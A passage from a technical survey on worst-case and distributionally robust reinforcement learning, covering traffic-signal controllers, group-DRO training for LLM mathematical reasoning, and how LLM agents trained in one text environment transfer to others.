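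The results include the average queue for every group, so we can calculate the user-oriented score for any k. The table assumes that the eight groups are equally likely and measures queues in vehicles, so lower is better.

| Controller | Average (k = 0) | k = 1 | k = 21 | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 74.0 | 80.4 | 103.7 | 105.2 |
| After retraining | 39.8 | 42.3 | 50.7 | 51.3 |

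Queues became shorter in every group, so every preference function favours the retrained controller. The experiment therefore can't tell us which criterion is better.

A list of bad environments can quickly go out of date. The group based on real Athens traffic was the worst at first, but after retraining it had the shortest queue of all, at 33 vehicles. Group 5, which originally had the second-shortest queue, became the worst. Its queue fell from 65 vehicles to 51, but the other groups improved more.

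The original controller had trained only on perfectly even demand, while the retrained one had trained on all eight groups. Ordinary domain randomisation over the same groups might have produced much of the gain, but the study doesn't include that comparison. Varied training could also explain why the retrained controller did better on an unseen pattern based on the city of Sioux Falls, with a queue of 38 vehicles instead of 66.

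### A larger grid and Monaco

A second study, *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (Pei, Borger and colleagues, 2026), uses 11 demand groups and has a fairer baseline, because the baseline controllers go through all the groups in every training episode. The bandit also keeps learning while the controllers retrain, so it can follow changes in which group is worst. The tests use a 5×5 grid and a simulated district of Monaco with 30 irregular intersections.

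The experimenters retrained controllers based on four learning algorithms. PPO is the policy-gradient method used in many of the robot experiments. IA2C and MA2C are actor-critic methods, and MA2C also gives each intersection's controller information about what neighbouring controllers are likely to do. IQL-LR estimates the value of each action with a linear formula. The table gives queue lengths, in vehicles, before and after retraining.

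| Network and algorithm | Mean over groups | Worst group | Which group is worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, IA2C | 115.0 → 109.0 | 219.5 → 179.7 | 3 → 3 |
| Grid, MA2C | 112.9 → 94.9 | 203.0 → 148.9 | 3 → 7 |
| Grid, IQL-LR | 159.6 → 104.2 | 351.1 → 279.7 | 3 → 3 |
| Grid, PPO | 94.5 → 16.7 | 250.0 → 33.7 | 3 → 5 |
| Monaco, IA2C | 55.3 → 15.7 | 203.2 → 55.5 | 11 → 2 |
| Monaco, MA2C | 19.4 → 13.7 | 48.9 → 47.2 | 2 → 2 |
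| Monaco, IQL-LR | 124.1 → 26.3 | 315.5 → 80.7 | 11 → 6 |
| Monaco, PPO | 64.4 → 15.8 | 215.1 → 55.1 | 11 → 2 |

Both the mean and the worst case improved every time, and a different group became the worst in five of the eight cases. The mean alone would have understated the worst group's improvement in some cases and overstated it in others. For IA2C on the grid, the mean queue fell by only about 5 per cent, while the worst group's queue fell by 18 per cent. For MA2C in Monaco, the mean queue fell by 29 per cent, but the worst group's queue barely shortened.

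Comparing the algorithms helps to distinguish demand that is hard for any controller from demand that a particular controller handles badly. On the grid, IA2C has a queue of 179.7 vehicles in group 3, which has heavy traffic from west to east. Retrained PPO's queue is at most 33.7 vehicles in every group, so at least 146 of the vehicles in IA2C's queue are avoidable. This excess corresponds to regret in the maze experiments. In Monaco, by contrast, three of the four retrained controllers have their longest queue in group 2, at between 47 and 56 vehicles. The road layout may make that demand pattern hard for any controller, in which case putting more weight on it would achieve little.

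It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the bandit, because the retrained controllers had much more training. The baselines trained for a million steps, and retraining added 1,000 episodes of 6,600 simulated seconds, or another 1.32 million steps at one decision every five seconds. Pei and colleagues leave a longer-trained baseline for future work. Some baselines were also very poor. In Monaco's group 11, traffic under IQL-LR moved at an average of 0.38 metres a second, which is close to gridlock, so almost any improvement would produce a large percentage gain. The study also does not include a comparison with actuated control, so a controller could cut its queues by three quarters and still perform worse than the signals already in use.

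The worst-group figures measure max-min performance over a fixed list of patterns, all seen in training. Each network also had one unseen pattern. The grid's was adapted from traffic in Hangzhou, and Monaco's came from a realistic demand dataset. All four algorithms did better on these unseen patterns after retraining. This is encouraging, but one unseen pattern per network is almost no evidence of performance at the low end of a distribution.

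These traffic results all come from the traffic simulator SUMO, and a field trial would involve changes that the demand groups leave out. Kwesiga and colleagues mention faulty sensors, and Pei and colleagues mention accidents, road closures and the extra traffic that better signals may attract. This extra traffic is a problem for any method with a fixed set or distribution, because the controller's own success changes the demand.

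### Worst-group training for mathematical reasoning

The traffic studies borrow their objective from group distributionally robust optimisation, a method from supervised learning. It divides the training cases into groups and tries to minimise the loss of the worst group:

min over θ of [ max over q of Σ q_b L_b(θ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L_b is the average loss in group b, and the weights q_b are non-negative and sum to 1. Since the adversary can put all its weight on one group, this is max-min robustness over groups.

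*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to language models that learn to solve mathematics problems by trial and error. For each problem, the training program keeps a running estimate of pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight attempts is correct. It sorts the problems into ten groups by this estimate, from below 10 per cent to above 90 per cent. A problem changes groups as the model gets better or worse at it.

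With groups like these, the lowest group's score can't measure progress. Problems leave that group once the model starts to solve them, so its pass@8 is always below about 10 per cent. The number of problems left in the group can change, however. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, still had about 45 per cent of its training problems there at the end of training. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the group was nearly empty by training step 430.

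The first of two methods, Prompt-GDRO, weights each training problem according to its bin. A bin's weight is proportional to exp(ηS), where S is a running average of the bin's loss and η is 0.65, so a bin whose average is higher by 1 gets about 1.9 times the weight. If S equals the current loss, these weights exactly solve a smoothed version of the max-min problem, and a larger η brings it closer to the true maximum.

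But this loss is a poor measure of how often the model fails. The underlying algorithm, GRPO, samples four answers to each problem from the model and scores each answer relative to the average of the four. These relative scores average to zero on easy and hard problems alike, and if all four answers are wrong, every score is zero. So the part of the loss that depends on these scores is close to zero at any difficulty, as long as the model has changed little since writing the answers.

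In practice, most of the weight went to bins with a pass@8 between 60 and 90 per cent. If every attempt at a problem has the same chance of success, the model solves these problems in roughly 11 to 25 per cent of attempts. This weighting is closer to the learnability sampling of the maze experiments than to max-min, which would concentrate on the problems the model almost never solves.

The second method, Rollout-GDRO, leaves the weights unchanged and varies how many answers the model writes, keeping the average at four. Panaganti and colleagues show that, to reduce noise in the updates, the number of answers for each bin should be proportional to the square root of its variance. With two equally common bins whose variances are 1 and 9, the best split is two answers for the first and six for the second. This lowers overall noise variance by 20 per cent compared with four answers for each.

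| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The table gives pass@8 after training. The paper reports gains of 9 to 13 per cent, which are relative to the baseline and equal 5 to 7 percentage points. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they may be slightly too high.

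These are averages, although the method takes its name from the worst group. Every model improved on all six test sets, but the gains ranged from almost nothing to 13 points. The only worst-group result is from a smaller experiment on MATH, a set of competition problems, where Prompt-GDRO raised single-attempt accuracy in the worst group from 33.9 to 39.6 per cent. A simpler group-based method reached 37.7 per cent.

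### Training an agent in one environment and testing it in others

A language-model agent works in turns. It reads a description of the situation, writes an action, and reads what happened. In deployment it may meet websites, tools and rules that differ from those in its training, a much bigger change than a new level from a familiar generator. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ask in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* whether training in one environment helps in others. They took two models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained each in one of five text environments, and tested it in all five:

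- WebShop: find and buy a product that matches a description
- SearchQA: answer questions with a search engine
- TextCraft: craft items as in the game Minecraft
- AlfWorld: do household tasks
- BabyAI: follow instructions in a grid world

The table shows how much each model's score, out of 100, changed with training. In each cell, the first number is for the 3-billion-parameter model and the second is for the 7-billion-parameter model.

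| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 / +57.9 | +2.2 / +2.1 | +4.0 / +7.1 | +9.9 / −2.4 | +9.1 / +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +7.7 / +18.5 | +18.1 / +14.9 | +8.3 / +1.6 | −1.1 / −9.8 | +3.9 / +13.3 |
| TextCraft | −0.8 / +9.7 | −1.5 / +1.0 | +59.4 / +47.3 | −2.2 / +4.9 | +1.9 / +11.0 |
| AlfWorld | +6.6 / +5.7 | −0.2 / −1.6 | +10.4 / +2.5 | +78.6 / +65.4 | +2.9 / +5.9 |
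| BabyAI | +13.1 / −18.3 | −1.0 / −1.8 | +2.3 / +5.6 | −8.7 / +1.6 | +24.7 / +21.8 |

The average gain in held-out environments was 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger one, but 12 of the 40 held-out scores fell. The largest drop was in WebShop, where the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI.

Whether this agent is better than the original depends on the user's preference. The next table gives the scores of four versions of the 7-billion-parameter model when the five environments are equally likely.

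| Training | Average (k = 0) | k = 1 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 37.4 | 30.5 | 26.6 |
| BabyAI | 39.2 | 25.7 | 10.3 |
| AlfWorld | 53.0 | 39.9 | 29.6 |
| TextCraft | 52.2 | 40.6 | 31.5 |

Training in BabyAI improved the model's plain average, but with even a mild extra weight on low scores (k = 1), the original model is better. The choice between AlfWorld and TextCraft also flips. These rankings need care because 30 points in one environment may be harder to get than 60 in another. A user could instead compare each agent with the best known agent for the environment, which gives a rough measure of regret.

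Xi and colleagues attribute the WebShop loss to the agent's reliance on a list of valid actions, which BabyAI provides at every step and other environments do not. This is plausible for the larger model, but the smaller one had the same training and gained 13.1 points on WebShop. Training in TextCraft also helped the larger model everywhere and hurt the smaller one in three of the four other environments. Training runs also vary by chance, so it would be risky to predict a single result in the table from the features of the environments.

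Some broader patterns are more convincing. Agents trained in SearchQA improved on WebShop at both sizes, probably because both tasks require good search queries. AlfWorld and SearchQA, which accept only strictly valid actions and give little feedback, were hard to transfer to. AlfWorld responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens", which doesn't indicate how to correct it.

Varying the difficulty within one environment was much less of a problem. Training the larger model on easy WebShop tasks alone raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. A developer who tested only on new WebShop tasks would see excellent generalisation and miss the results in other environments.

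Training in several environments one after another mostly preserved earlier skills. The larger model scored 86.5 on WebShop after training there, and still scored 86.3 after further training in TextCraft. But scores on held-out environments could still fall. An agent trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 on WebShop, then 23.0 after further training in BabyAI.

### When every held-out score falls

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. The study starts from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and repeats each experiment with three random seeds. Its four environments are WebShop, AlfWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory). The model first learned from examples of play in WebShop, AlfWorld and SciWorld, because it could solve hardly any SciWorld tasks without this warm-up. The table shows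 the change in success rate, in percentage points, after reinforcement learning in one environment.

| Trained in | AlfWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | +60.6 | −7.8 | −4.3 | −8.0 |
| WebShop | −4.9 | +28.7 | −5.1 | −4.2 |
| Sokoban | −1.9 | −4.3 | +35.7 | −5.0 |
| SciWorld | −2.1 | −2.5 | −2.1 | +20.2 |

All 12 held-out scores fell, although the mean of each row is still positive. Xi and colleagues found mostly positive results, and the different starting points may partly explain the contrast. Their models had no special preparation for the five environments, so training in any of them could teach the general routine of acting in turns. The warmed-up Llama model had already learned that routine and had more specific skills to lose.

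Liu and colleagues suggest that two features of the training environment go with smaller losses: long, detailed descriptions of the situation, and tasks that need long plans. SciWorld and Sokoban did best as training environments, even though Sokoban is an abstract puzzle, and the more realistic AlfWorld did worst. Four environments are too few to establish much of a correlation, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their measure of planning is also crude: the average number of steps in an attempt, with failed attempts counted as 50. The values for SciWorld, Sokoban and AlfWorld all lie between 42 and 44.

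An intervention strengthens the evidence for detailed descriptions. The experimenters added irrelevant text, such as a remark that a wall is blue, to half of the training episodes without changing the task. Adding this text to WebShop training raised the agent's success rate in AlfWorld from 17.0 to 25.8 per cent and also improved its performance in Sokoban and SciWorld. The combined held-out success rate rose by a third, compared with only 6 or 7 per cent when the text was added to AlfWorld or Sokoban training.

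Even here, the combined figure can obscure a drop in performance on one task. Without the warm-up on examples, adding extra text during AlfWorld training raised the success rate on WebShop from 15.2 to 23.8 per cent but lowered it on Sokoban from 14.0 to 11.2 per cent.

The warm-up also had a mixed effect. It helped to preserve performance in the environments it covered. After training in Sokoban, the success rate in WebShop fell by 11 per cent of its starting value with the warm-up and by 56 per cent without it. But the warm-up did not include Sokoban, and after training in WebShop, the success rate there fell from 14.1 to 9.0 per cent with the warm-up and stayed about the same without it. Developers who prepare a model on the environments they expect may therefore make it worse in others. Letting the model reason step by step during training and testing helped to preserve held-out performance,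 though it didn't always raise the score in the training environment.

Both studies measure performance in held-out environments, but neither samples those environments from a deployment distribution. With three or four test environments per agent, the lowest score is a warning, not an estimate of how bad the worst 5 per cent of deployments would be.

### Tasks that the model stops solving

An average can also hide losses inside a single environment. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in environments whose descriptions were unfamiliar to them, including Sokoban drawn with text symbols. They tested each model in the environment it was trained in, so the results don't measure transfer. After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded in 25.6 per cent of single attempts at Sokoban, up from 16.3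 per cent. But the share of puzzles it solved at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) fell from 47.3 to 34.0 per cent.

If every puzzle had been equally hard, the trained model's success rate of 25.6 per cent would have produced a pass@8 of about 91 per cent. The model must therefore have succeeded often on some puzzles and almost never on the rest. To estimate how this affects a user who cares about the worst results, we can treat each puzzle as an environment. Suppose each model always fails on the puzzles it didn't solve in eight attempts and succeeds equally often on each of the others. The trained model then has the higher user-oriented score at k = 0 and k = 1, but the original model overtakes it at k ≈ 1.4.

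Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to a poor grasp of how the environment works. They have the model play first, then train it to describe the current state and predict the next one, and only then train it for reward. In Sokoban this raised the success rate of single attempts to 59.8 per cent and pass@8 to 69.5 per cent. The model could therefore recover many of the puzzles it had stopped solving without any reweighting.
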